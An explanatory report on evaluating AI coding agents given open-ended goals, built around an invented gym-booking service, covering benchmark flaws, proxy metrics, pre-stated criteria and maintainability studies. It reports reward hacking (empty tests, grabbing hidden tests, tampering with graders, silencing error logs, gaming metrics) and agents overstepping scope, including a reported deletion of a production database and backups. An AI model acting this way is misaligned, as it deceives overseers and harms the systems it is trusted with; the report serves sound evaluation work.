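# Evaluating AI agent work on open-ended goals without reliable success metrics

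## Why some agent work cannot be scored automatically

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read files and run commands, then choose its next step based on the results, often for hours without supervision. Programmers adopted agents early and widely. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. A program can score an agent's work on many tasks. When an agent fixes a known bug, for example, the program can check that a test that used to fail now passes. But people also give agents open-ended goals, which have no agreed finishing point and no complete test of success. For these goals, an automatic score either doesn't exist or measures something narrower than what the person asked for.

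Suppose a company runs a web service that handles bookings and payments for a chain of gyms. On Friday evening, an engineer gives an agent access to the service's 200,000 lines of code and one instruction, "improve this codebase". By Monday morning, the agent has submitted 400 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer must approve before they are merged into the project. Some rename variables, some rewrite database queries, many delete code that looked unused, and a few dozen add tests. The service still starts and passes all its old tests, but that isn't enough to tell whether the codebase is better than it was on Friday.

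### What an automatic grader needs

Most software projects keep a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. In the gym service, one test might fill the last place in a yoga class and then check that the next customer can't book the class. An automatic grader is a program that marks work pass or fail without human judgment, usually by running tests like these.

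*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, describes a typical procedure. The agent receives a written description of a problem and a copy of the project from a fixed point in its history, and may edit files and run commands freely. When it stops, the grading program discards any changes the agent made to the files where the hidden tests will go, installs those tests, and runs two groups of them. The first group failed before the agent started and should now pass, while the second already passed and should still pass, which guards against regressions (changes that break something that worked before).

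Graders of this kind are fast, cheap and repeatable, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, but they need tasks with unambiguous pass criteria. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which is easy to get wrong. In one faulty task it describes, the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place, so an agent can write a correct script and still fail. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, states the requirement more generally. It says that a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, needs tasks that are precisely specified and that a machine can verify.

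A program can check only a small part of the goal "improve this codebase". It can check that all the old tests still pass, that the search page answers within 300 milliseconds on a particular machine with particular data, or that no function runs past 100 lines. These checks are possible because somebody has already replaced "improve" with specific conditions. Those conditions don't measure whether the new names help a newcomer find her way around, or whether the payment code will be easy to modify when the tax rules change.

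Even large jobs can be scored automatically. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, described on its podcast a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy to compare against. In the hardest task he was sure agents could complete, the original program had about 16,000 lines. He guessed that the task would take an unassisted engineer several weeks, but called this extremely speculative. Adamczewski attributes the agents' success to the precision of the task, which specifies exactly what the program must output for a given input, so an agent can tell how far it has got and keep going.

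The gym service also has a working copy, Friday's version. Comparing Monday's version with it can show that the two behave the same, but not that Monday's is better.

### Goals, tests and time

Some agent work can't be scored automatically partly because people haven't agreed on the goal. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, and the first is that everyone agrees what a good solution is. The others are that checking takes seconds, that many solutions can be checked at once, that the check tracks quality closely, and that it can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them. At the gym company, the person who pays for the servers wants lower bills, the engineer on night duty wants fewer alarms, and the newest hire wants code she can read. A database query tuned by hand for speed may please the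 person paying for the servers and annoy the new hire. Better tests won't settle that disagreement, so someone has to decide which goal takes priority.

Even if they do decide, there may be no complete test of what they decided on. Software engineers have studied this difficulty for decades as the oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour in a program. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to 1978 and formalise it, writing *D* for the oracle one actually has and *G* for an imaginary one that is always right. The real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, meaning that *D(a)* implies *G(a)* for any observed behaviour *a*. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, meaning that *G(a)* implies *D(a)*. In general no oracle is both sound and complete, and outside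 trivial cases nobody can know *G*.

Testers instead rely on partial oracles. They can check whether the system crashes, since a crash is nearly always wrong, or compare its behavior with that of a previous version. When these checks are not enough, Barr and colleagues write, the last source of judgment is a person, who may know expectations that nobody wrote down.

Both kinds of failure occur even in tasks that people chose because tests could grade them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI investigators, with a human making the final call, judged 200 of those broken, and a panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some tests checked too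 little and let incomplete fixes pass, which makes the tests unsound in Barr's terms. Others required details that the task never mentioned and rejected working solutions, which makes them incomplete. OpenAI says these tests were too strict because a contributor had written them to check one particular change, not to judge other solutions.

Some work can't be scored when the agent finishes because its effects appear much later. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to verify. The same problem occurs in code. Suppose the agent deletes a routine that nothing seems to call, because it runs only once a year to close the accounts. The service then fails in January, although every test passed in October. Maintainability is even harder to score, because it concerns changes that nobody has requested yet, so even a flawless test of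 present behaviour wouldn't measure it.

### Proxy measures and what optimisation does to them

Evaluators cannot measure quality directly, so they use a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for it, as test results stand in for good code. Social scientists have long done the same. They call the thing behind the measure a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly the way a person's height can. A measure's construct validity is how well it captures the construct it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychological testing, where personality could not be measured directly either, and distinguishes several aspects of it. One is content validity, which is whether a test covers everything important about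 its subject. A test suite for the gym service may cover bookings well and still have poor content validity for "good code", because none of its tests checks readability.

A proxy also tends to get worse with use. Kapoor and colleagues argue that anything precise enough to benchmark is precise enough to optimise for. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and a program that can grade a benchmark can also supply those rewards; some platforms already serve both purposes. Keeping the test tasks secret is only a partial solution, since developers can train on very similar ones. Wei goes further, proposing a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As evidence, he points out that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also grants that benchmarks without most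 of his five properties struggle to become popular, so we can infer little from this record about how AI would have done on them.

Frontier models went from passing 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score around 70%, so at least roughly one in eight of the passes must have come on a broken task. The rise could still reflect real progress. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues on the same podcast that a high score is decent evidence about tasks like those in the benchmark, and that people go wrong by expecting more. Adamczewski is more doubtful, because he has repeatedly seen scores soar while the practical effect lagged. He suspects that something about long real-world work is hard to capture in a benchmark. Even Burnham's modest reading helps little with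 an open-ended goal like "improve this codebase", because it's hard to say which benchmark tasks resemble it. Kapoor and colleagues note that maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the tests, and they propose supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, which are close qualitative studies of one or a few long real tasks.

Agents sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means raising the measured score by means that don't serve the goal behind it. If the engineer had asked for higher test coverage (the share of the code that runs during testing), the agent could have written hundreds of tests that run the code and check nothing. *FrogNano* also counts obtaining the hidden tests and tampering with the grading system as reward hacking, and it records whether the agent tried separately from whether the attempt could have changed the score. An agent may also make an honest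 attempt to fix a bug, miss half of it, and pass because the tests missed the same half. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats that as an ordinary false positive caused by weak tests, and identifies reward hacking by how the agent passed. A grader that sees only the finished code can't always distinguish reward hacking from an honest but incomplete fix.

### What the builders say

Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, from 12 organisations, and then surveyed 80 more. Of the 20, 18 said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. Some said existing tests became the standard simply because they existed, even when they were out of date or rejected a better solution. One practitioner could run the same model twice in the same setup and get two different scores. Another said public benchmarks stopped being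 a useful reference within about three months because developers deliberately optimised for them. Running a trustworthy evaluation after every change can also cost more than a team is willing to pay.

One participant called the quality that tests miss "taste". He said an exceptional senior developer differs from a strong graduate largely in knowing where to make a change and what sort of change would be good. He then asked, "how do we define this quality explicitly, measure it", and had no answer. Suppose customers of the gym service can sometimes double-book a class, and bookings enter the system in five places. One pull request adds a check in each of the five. Another adds a single check to the function that all five already call. Both pass every test, but most experienced engineers would quickly choose the second. Another interviewee complained that agents tend toward the first kind of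 change, piling conditions onto large blocks of code and creating one helper function after another.

The study also describes "comprehension debt", in which teams knowingly accept working code that no one can yet explain or safely change. One engineer said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had begun to give up reading them.

These are self-reports, and 15 of the 20 interviewees work at large technology companies. All of them build or ship agents, which should bias their accounts towards optimism. Their complaint about evaluation is more believable because it reflects badly on their own products, but the interviews don't establish how often the untrusted signals are wrong.

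### Four questions about one weekend

"Did it work?" can mean at least four things: whether the product is better, whether the code runs faster, whether people saved time, and whether the result was worth having. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Suppose the invented service's search page now answers in half the time, but the code has two near-identical payment helpers where it used to have one. One of the rewritten queries also drops a rule about refunds on cancelled classes, so the product is worse than it was on Friday for a customer who is owed money.

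Whether the agent saves time depends on what the team would have done without it. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to review each pull request, reviewing 400 takes 133 hours, more than three working weeks. Writing the same changes by hand might have taken two hours each, or 800 hours in total, and by that comparison the team saved 667 hours. But most of the changes would never have been written by hand, so compared with what the team would really have done that month, it may have lost three weeks. One of Lyu's interviewees said that he now does in a day what used to take him two to four weeks, and that this kind of individual speed can slow down a whole team.

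Measuring an improvement doesn't establish how much it is worth. If the company plans to replace its search page in spring, doubling the speed will help for only a few months, and customers may not notice. An interviewee in the same study worked at an organisation where AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, and he had no way to put a monetary value on any of it.

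Metrics can also understate the value of an agent's work. For example, one of the 400 pull requests might fix a security flaw that could have let a stranger read members' home addresses. The fix makes nothing faster, took someone an afternoon to check, and will never be visible to customers, yet it might be worth more than the other 399 combined.

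## Stating what would count as improvement before the run

If the engineer at the gym company waits until Monday to decide what "improve" meant, she'll decide with the results in front of her. Search got faster, so speed will look like the goal. A colleague who cares about something else can pick another number and reach the opposite verdict on the same 400 pull requests. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the public quarrel over two agent projects, a C compiler and a web browser, arose because their makers hadn't said clearly what they were measuring. Writing the criteria down on Friday, before the run, is safer. It also changes the work, because agents tend to guess at whatever a request leaves out.

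### What agents do with an incomplete request

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks with a known right outcome and rewrote each one six ways, making the goal, the background information or the restrictions either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input), for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished 77% of runs and kept to the restrictions in almost 99%. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents still finished 77.5%, but every one of those runs broke a restriction, so none counted as a success.

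That zero partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers planted tools that reached protected data and agents can't be expected to follow a rule they were never given. The 99% is more useful to an evaluator, since it suggests that on short tasks like these, stating a restriction is nearly always enough. Missing goals cut completion to about 14%, although some of those agents had stopped to ask a question and the experiment gave no replies. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by substituting the results of fully instructed runs wherever an agent had asked. By this estimate, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when restrictions were missing, because agents seldom asked about those.

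In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mostly small models on the upkeep of live systems, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. In the runs where an agent acted, it touched the wrong thing or went further than it should have 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target of the instruction grew vaguer. As the intended action grew vaguer, they asked more questions at first, but fewer at the vaguest level. The researchers' explanation is that an unclear target gives the agent something to ask about (which branch?), while an unclear intention doesn't. The instruction "Improve this codebase" has a clear target but a very unclear intention.

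Field data look somewhat better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on minimal ones. Anthropic warns that the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. A person was also present in these sessions, but nobody at the gym company will be available to answer questions at two on Saturday morning.

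The agent should therefore ask what the client wants before it starts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Clar* on 100 jobs based on real commissions from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The agent could question a simulated client without limit, then had to build the software alone. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, passed every acceptance test on 6% of the jobs without asking anything, on 49% after asking, and on 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The improvement is large, but the simulated client was a language model that had the complete requirements, whereas a company that wants its code "improved" has no such document to answer from.

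Some gaps also come to light only once work has begun, so one round of questions on Friday won't be enough. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues planted three to five gaps in each task and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person. On database tasks, when Claude Opus 4.6 could explore the database, it resolved 61% of the gaps by asking, compared with 11% when it could only read the task description. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 69% of software tasks when it had full information, and on 9% when it had to work out for itself what to ask. The test is deliberately severe, because a single unresolved gap makes the agent fail the task.

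### The procedure

The engineer starts by naming the decision that the evaluation will inform, which is whether to keep this weekend's changes. For that, she needs evidence about these changes. If she were deciding whether to let the agent do this every weekend, she would need evidence about the agent, and one weekend is a sample of one.

Then she splits the goal into claims that could turn out false. "Our engineers can add a feature in fewer hours than before" is such a claim, but almost no evidence could disprove "the code is cleaner." After some argument with her colleagues, she settles on three claims and picks the evidence for each. The company and the figures in this example are invented.

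| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Guard against gaming | Later look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to change | Engineers' hours on six small feature requests, once on the old version and once on the new, with different people | At least 25% fewer hours in total | The requests stay sealed until the agent has stopped | April, using the changes the team has really made by then |
| Fewer failures | Failed bookings and payments per 10,000 attempts, over the four weeks after release | 8 or fewer, against 12 now | Counts come from the payment company and the front desks, because an agent can silence the service's own error log | End of January, after the accounts close |
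| Faster responses | Time within which 95% of searches return, replaying one day's recorded traffic on the same machine | 400 milliseconds or less, against 600 now | The agent has never seen that day's traffic, and every answer must match the old version's | Mid-January, when gyms are busiest |

Writing the table reveals problems that the word "improve" had hidden. The first row needs twelve pieces of work at three hours each. Those 36 hours would be enough to review 108 pull requests, so the company may prefer weaker evidence that takes less time to collect. The second row can't be filled in until the changes are live, so the company has to decide first whether to release them based on the other evidence, and then, four weeks later, whether to keep them.

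The threshold also has to suit the amount of data. If the company releases cautiously to two gyms that handle 5,000 attempts in those four weeks, an unchanged service would be expected to produce six failures, and the threshold allows four. If failures are independent, an unchanged service would still produce four or fewer about 29% of the time. With 100,000 attempts, a fall from 120 failures to 80 would be unlikely to happen by chance.

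Next she lists what must not get worse. These guard conditions cover harms that her three claims would miss, like the lost refund rule. She can copy the method Ji and colleagues used in their tests. For each task, they listed what the agent should change and what had to stay untouched, then compared the state of the system before and after the run against both lists. They had in mind real cases such as the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups. The engineer writes that refunds must come out as before, no code may be deleted without its owner's approval, and the agent must have no access to live customer data. She also caps the weekend's output at 60 pull requests, or 20 hours of review.

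Many teams already give agents standing instructions of this kind, but these vary. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 files of such rules at a large technology company. Some limited the agent strictly to the request and ruled out unrelated tidying. Others invoked the "Boy Scout Rule" of leaving the code cleaner than you found it. An agent given both rules has to choose between them, so the engineer should decide before the run which one applies.

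She also records the starting state: the exact version of the code, the test data and the results of every measure. It helps to run each measure several times on the unchanged code to see how much the results vary. If two identical runs of the search test differ by 40 milliseconds, a later gain of 30 milliseconds could be noise.

She then reserves some held-out checks, which the agent can't see or optimise for while it works. These include the sealed feature requests and the unseen day of traffic, which must stay out of the codebase, where the agent would find them. Li and colleagues wanted to quiz each agent on the client's requirements, but realised that a question can reveal a requirement the agent had missed, so they quizzed it in a separate run from the one that wrote the software. They also confirmed that their tests accepted a second correct program, written differently, and rejected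 one with a deliberate mistake. Once the result of a held-out check has guided another round of work, the next round needs a new check.

The next things to state are the budget, the stopping rule and what human help is allowed. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, the run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had approved it. A limit on each activity would have caught this earlier than a limit on the total. The stopping rule should be something like "Monday at 7 a.m. or $2,000, whichever comes first", because a person who can stop the run at any time can stop it when the numbers look good.

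The meaning of the result depends on the rules about human help. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it on how often it needed unnecessary help, but that some requests were fine, such as getting past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out). They feared that without this exception the agent would avoid asking even when it should. People stepped in five times, but four of those were due to Apple's requirements or faults in the set-up, so the agent's score was one. If they had written the rule afterwards, they could have argued for several other scores. The gym engineer may supply passwords and facts about the business but no advice on how to fix anything, and she logs the time and reason for each contact. If a question goes unanswered for an hour, the agent does not make that change and writes the question down.

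Finally, the plan specifies who decides, preferably someone other than the engineer who launched the agent, and what happens if the results conflict. In this example, the head of engineering decides, and any changes that break a guard condition are blocked, no matter how fast the search page has become.

Rehearsing on a small part of the code before the real run can show whether the plan works. Kapoor and colleagues did two rehearsals and found faults in their set-up.

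### One target or several, shown or hidden, fixed or revised

A single target gives a clear verdict, but it also gives an agent a reason to sacrifice whatever the target leaves out. Several targets make that harder but offer more chances to pass by luck. If each of three independent claims has a 5% chance of clearing its threshold by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With twenty claims, it is 64%. Requiring all the claims to pass makes it easy to miss real improvements. If three improvements are real and each measure has an 80% chance of detecting its own, all three pass only about half the time. A sensible compromise is to name one claim in advance as the main basis for the decision (for the gym company, fewer failures) and report the others beside it.

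Studies of incomplete requests suggest telling the agent its aims and every restriction. If an agent breaks a rule it wasn't told about, that mostly shows that the rule was missing from its instructions. The test cases should stay hidden, because an agent that knows the exact searches the test will replay can store the answers. Perhaps the thresholds should stay hidden too, since an agent that knows about the 400-millisecond threshold has little reason to go on to 300.

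Fixing criteria in advance stops people from choosing whichever measure makes the result look best. Yet people often learn what they want by seeing work they don't like. In the client conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request had emerged a quarter of the way through, leaving nearly a third for later. The engineer can add new criteria, with a date and a reason, and still report the verdict under the old ones. The head of engineering should know if the two verdicts differ.

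A more basic objection is that stating the claims in advance turns an open-ended goal into a narrow one. Somebody who asks for an improved codebase may be hoping for an improvement she couldn't have named, such as the fix for the flaw that exposed members' home addresses, which none of the three claims covers. The usual reply is that evaluators can report unforeseen findings separately, label them as unforeseen, and check each on its own merits. But an agent that has read the three claims may work on them all weekend and never find the flaw. The engineer could reserve a tenth of the budget for anything else the agent thinks worth fixing. The address fix would then count as an improvement once somebody had reproduced the flaw on Friday's version.

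## Measuring a codebase before and after the agent's changes

The gym company's first claim was that engineers could add a feature in fewer hours than before, and checking it would take 36 hours of engineers' time. A program can instead compute dozens of numbers from Friday's and Monday's code in a few minutes. But all of these numbers can improve while the code gets no better, and there is little evidence that they predict how hard the next change will be. Some are still worth having, mostly as warnings.

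### Seven things a program can count

| Measure | How a program computes it | What it can show | How it can improve when the code hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Run the same tests on both versions and count the passes | Something that worked on Friday no longer works | The agent deletes or loosens a failing test, or adds hundreds of easy ones |
| Coverage | Lines that run during testing, divided by all lines that could run | Which code no test touches | New tests run the code and check nothing |
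| Mutation score | Plant small faults one at a time, then divide the faults that make a test fail by all the faults planted | Whether the tests would notice a mistake | New tests pin down every detail of present behaviour, bugs included |
| Complexity | For each function, count the independent paths through it, roughly the number of branches plus one (cyclomatic complexity) | Functions that are hard to follow and to test fully | The agent cuts a long function into pieces that make sense only together |
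| Duplication | Lines in copied or nearly copied blocks, divided by all lines | Places where one later change will mean several edits | The agent merges code that looks alike but serves different purposes |
| Static-analysis warnings | Compare the code, without running it, against rules for likely bugs, security holes and bad style | Known kinds of mistake | The agent adds comments that switch the rules off |
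| Churn | The share of new lines that somebody changes or deletes within, say, 90 days | Code that didn't last | Nobody uses the code, or nobody dares to touch it |

Several of these measures are fractions, and an agent can improve a fraction by changing the denominator. Suppose tests run 120,000 of the gym service's 200,000 lines, which is 60% coverage. If the agent deletes 20,000 lines that no test runs, coverage rises to 67% with no new tests. The deletion is a real improvement if that code was dead, but not if the service used it to close the accounts every January.

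Warnings have the same problem. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube, a static-analysis program, on the code just before and just after each of 1,210 bug fixes by agents was merged. It divided the number of issues by the number of lines modified to allow for the size of each fix. Six issues in a 300-line change, for example, are 20 per thousand lines. An agent that pads the change with 300 harmless lines halves that figure, so the report should also include the raw counts.

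Mutation scores are harder to inflate than coverage, because a test that checks nothing can't catch a fault. In the booking code, a planted fault might change "fewer than 20 people" to "20 or fewer", which lets a twenty-first customer into a full class. A good test would fail when run against that change. If the test suite takes six minutes and the program plants 5,000 faults, running every test against every fault takes 500 hours of machine time, so a team would normally use a sample. Some planted faults also change nothing that a test could observe, so a perfect score is out of reach. Because Monday's code differs from Friday's, the planted faults differ too. It's fairer to run both sets of tests against the same faults in Friday's code, wherever the new tests still work with it.

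Measuring the complexity of a whole codebase requires a rule for combining thousands of functions into one number. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives each function a mass equal to its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines. Its "erosion" score is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. For example, a small program might have one function of complexity 16 and 64 lines, and eight functions of complexity 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 8 = 128, and the small ones have 4 × 4 = 16 each, also 128 in total, so erosion is 50%. If the large function is split in two, with seven of its fifteen branches in one half and eight in the other, the halves have complexities of 8 and 9. Erosion then drops to zero, even though a reader still has to follow the same fifteen branches.

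### Code that passes the tests and fails on structure

A more specific check looks for one design fault at a time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 small C++ projects for *Needle in the Repo*, each with a request that a programmer could meet by following the project's design or by taking a shortcut. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a second hidden program checks for the shortcut. In one project, the agent has to extend an addition function to handle more and more types of number. Most of the 23 configurations tested (models with or without agent tools) wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The copies pass every test, but each new type will need another copy, whereas one generic definition would cover them all.

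Of 483 attempts, 36.2% passed both the tests and the structure check. Zhu and colleagues report that another 64 attempts, or 13.3%, passed every test and failed only on structure, but their breakdown by project adds up to 32, so the share may be nearer 7%. The success rate fell from 53.5% on projects with a single change to 20.6% on projects with several changes in a row.

The checks depend on Zhu and colleagues' idea of good design. One check searches for particular number-parsing commands outside the files where they belong, so it could reject a sound solution they hadn't anticipated. They did test each check on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses. Still, five of the 21 projects remained unsolved in every configuration, which could mean that they are hard or that their checks accept too few designs.

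A company can use the method for the few design rules it cares about most. The gym's engineers might require that only the payments module contact the card processor. A short program can check that rule on both versions, and an agent can't satisfy it by padding or splitting code.

### Giving both versions the same new work

The direct way to find out whether code has become easier to change is to change it. The engineer already plans to do this with six sealed feature requests. The requests should be typical of what the team expects to build, such as a waiting list or a student discount, and each needs hidden tests. The tests must call the running service from outside, as a customer's phone would, because a test that calls an internal function will fail on a version that has renamed it.

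The worker on Friday's version and the worker on Monday's get the same instructions and limits. For each attempt, the engineer records whether the new feature works, how much effort it took and how many old tests broke. Effort matters because both workers may finish the feature, one after an hour and the other after a day.

Human workers differ in skill, which adds noise, and a person who repeats a task is quicker the second time. Agents can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, and they are cheap. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind with agents and capped each attempt at $3. At that price, trying 40 tasks three times on each version would cost the gym company at most $720. The hidden tests cost far more, because at two hours a task they take 80 hours of an engineer's time.

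Even 40 tasks may be too few to show which version is better, because tasks that succeed on both versions or fail on both don't help distinguish them. Suppose the results differ on ten tasks, and seven of those succeed only on Monday's version. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would still occur 34% of the time. The engineer would need more tasks, or would have to rely on the differences in effort.

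An agent may find code easy to extend because a similar model wrote it, so a different model should make at least some of the attempts. If the gym's staff will maintain the service, people should attempt a few of the tasks.

### What happened when agents inherited agent code

Patel and colleagues used the same design to compare agent code with human code. They took tasks from four coding benchmarks and removed the code inside the functions relevant to each one, leaving only the functions' names and inputs. An agent then rewrote the functions from a written description. The researchers kept the rewrite only if it passed the old tests and had not already solved the benchmark task by accident. The agent then attempted the benchmark task twice, once on the original human code and once on its own rewrite. In total, 406 tasks met both conditions for all four models.

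In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent code than when they built on human code. The largest fall was from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The clearest gain was 6.2 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but that benchmark had only 16 shared tasks, so the gain amounts to one task. Over the whole experiment, including tasks that not every model shared, results differed between human and agent code 454 times, and the result was better with human code in 64.3% of those cases. Each attempt ran only once, so some of these differences were due to luck, but luck alone should have favoured each side about equally.

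The researchers then looked for what predicted the winner and found that neither the complexity nor the size of the inherited code did. This is evidence against the usual metrics, but it isn't decisive, because the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect and the average rewrite covered only three or four functions.

A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, such as by returning a default value when the human version raised an error. The odds that the human code won were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. But when a model judge (a language model used to grade work) examined 262 failures on agent code with some change in behaviour, it traced only about a fifth of them to that change.

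Some of the gap may have causes other than maintainability. OpenAI's audit found that some SWE-Bench Pro tests require details of one solution, and a rewrite is more likely than the original to differ in those details. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the human versions in training. The gym company can avoid both problems because its code is private and its follow-up tests are new.

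### When the agent keeps building on its own work

Patel and colleagues looked at two steps, but an agent that submits 400 pull requests in a weekend builds on its own work repeatedly. Orlanski and colleagues studied this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. The agent starts from scratch and sees one stage at a time. At each new stage, it has its earlier code but no record of the earlier conversation. One problem first asks for a tool that searches Python code, then requires support for two more languages, and finally for another three, so an agent that designed the whole tool around Python has a lot to rewrite.

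Erosion rose in 77% of these runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent pasted in nearly identical branches for each new option. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Average erosion was 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. At the median, erosion also grew about a fifth as fast in the GitHub projects, but this difference is harder to interpret because a stage of a benchmark problem and the gap between two sampled versions of an old project aren't the same amount of work.

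Their experiment with prompts is more useful to the gym company. When they told agents to avoid a list of bad habits, GPT 5.5's erosion score fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion made the next change much harder, cleaner code should have helped in the later stages. The extra instructions may have interfered with the work, or three to eight stages may be too few for the benefit to appear. Either way, the result gives little support for treating a lower erosion score as an improvement in itself.

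*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on repeated changes to existing software. The benchmark is evidently a renamed EvoClaw, since Deng and Chen describe the same method and report the same best results in *EvoClaw*, a post on the blog of the agent developer OpenHands. The benchmark contains 98 milestones, each a group of related changes from the history of one of seven open-source projects. In one condition, the agent gets a clean official copy of the project for every milestone. In the other, it continues from its own earlier work. Scores were above 80% in the first condition and at most 38.03% in the second.

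The score combines two quantities. Suppose a milestone requires 50 new behaviours, each with its own test, and the agent delivers 30 of them but breaks 10 tests that used to pass. Recall, the share of required behaviours delivered, is 30/50 = 0.60. Precision is the share of changed test results that changed for the better. That would be 30/40 = 0.75, but the paper's formula adds 1 to the top and bottom so that it still works when nothing has changed, which gives 31/41, or 0.756. The score is their harmonic mean (also called F1), an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

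2 × 0.756 × 0.60 / (0.756 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Using the plain precision of 0.75 gives the same rounded score. An agent that changes nothing has perfect precision and zero recall, so it scores zero.

Recall and precision are more informative separately than the score. Over successive milestones, recall rose almost linearly while precision levelled off. The agents could still add features, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them.

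The formula's result depends heavily on how many tests cover the same code. The average milestone has 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour. If the agent in the example had broken 200 tests instead of 10 through a single mistake in the login code, its score would have dropped to 0.22. An evaluator should therefore also count the separate causes behind the broken tests.

The gap of more than 40 points isn't directly comparable with Patel and colleagues' much milder results. They discarded rewrites that failed the old tests, whereas in *SWE-Milestone* the agent inherits all its own bugs and unfinished features, so the gap reflects both broken code and working code that is hard to extend. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* ran agents through 963 pull requests in sequence across six Python projects and found that testing tasks in isolation overestimates performance by up to 20 points.

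### After the merge

Benchmarks can't show what happens to agent code in ordinary use. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For every line a person or an agent added, they checked whether a later change had altered or removed it, and classified the purpose of that change.

Lines written by agents and lines written by humans changed at similar rates overall. But the rate of corrections, which are mostly bug fixes, was 46% higher for agent lines. An ordinary churn figure would not have shown this difference, because it counts a line replaced for a new feature the same as a line replaced because it was wrong.

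The projects decided which work to give to agents, so the extra corrections may partly reflect the kind of work agents got. But Xia and Miller identified agent code by the signatures that tools leave on it, so any unsigned agent code counted as human, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

They also found that an agent's code needed about 6% more maintenance for every 10-point rise in the share of changes that a project merged without review. Review may prevent some of that work, or projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

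The gym company can copy this method with almost no extra work. If it labels the agent's changes when it merges them, it can count in April how many of the agent's lines have needed a fix, and do the same for lines its staff wrote in the same months.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement about whether agent code is worse comes from the choice of measure. In Xia and Miller's data, agent code looks about the same when all maintenance is counted, but clearly worse when only corrections are counted.

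The effect also depends on the kind of task. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, inheriting agent code lowered performance by an average of 4 points on bug fixes and 8 on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). An agent told to "improve this codebase" is likely to do a lot of refactoring.

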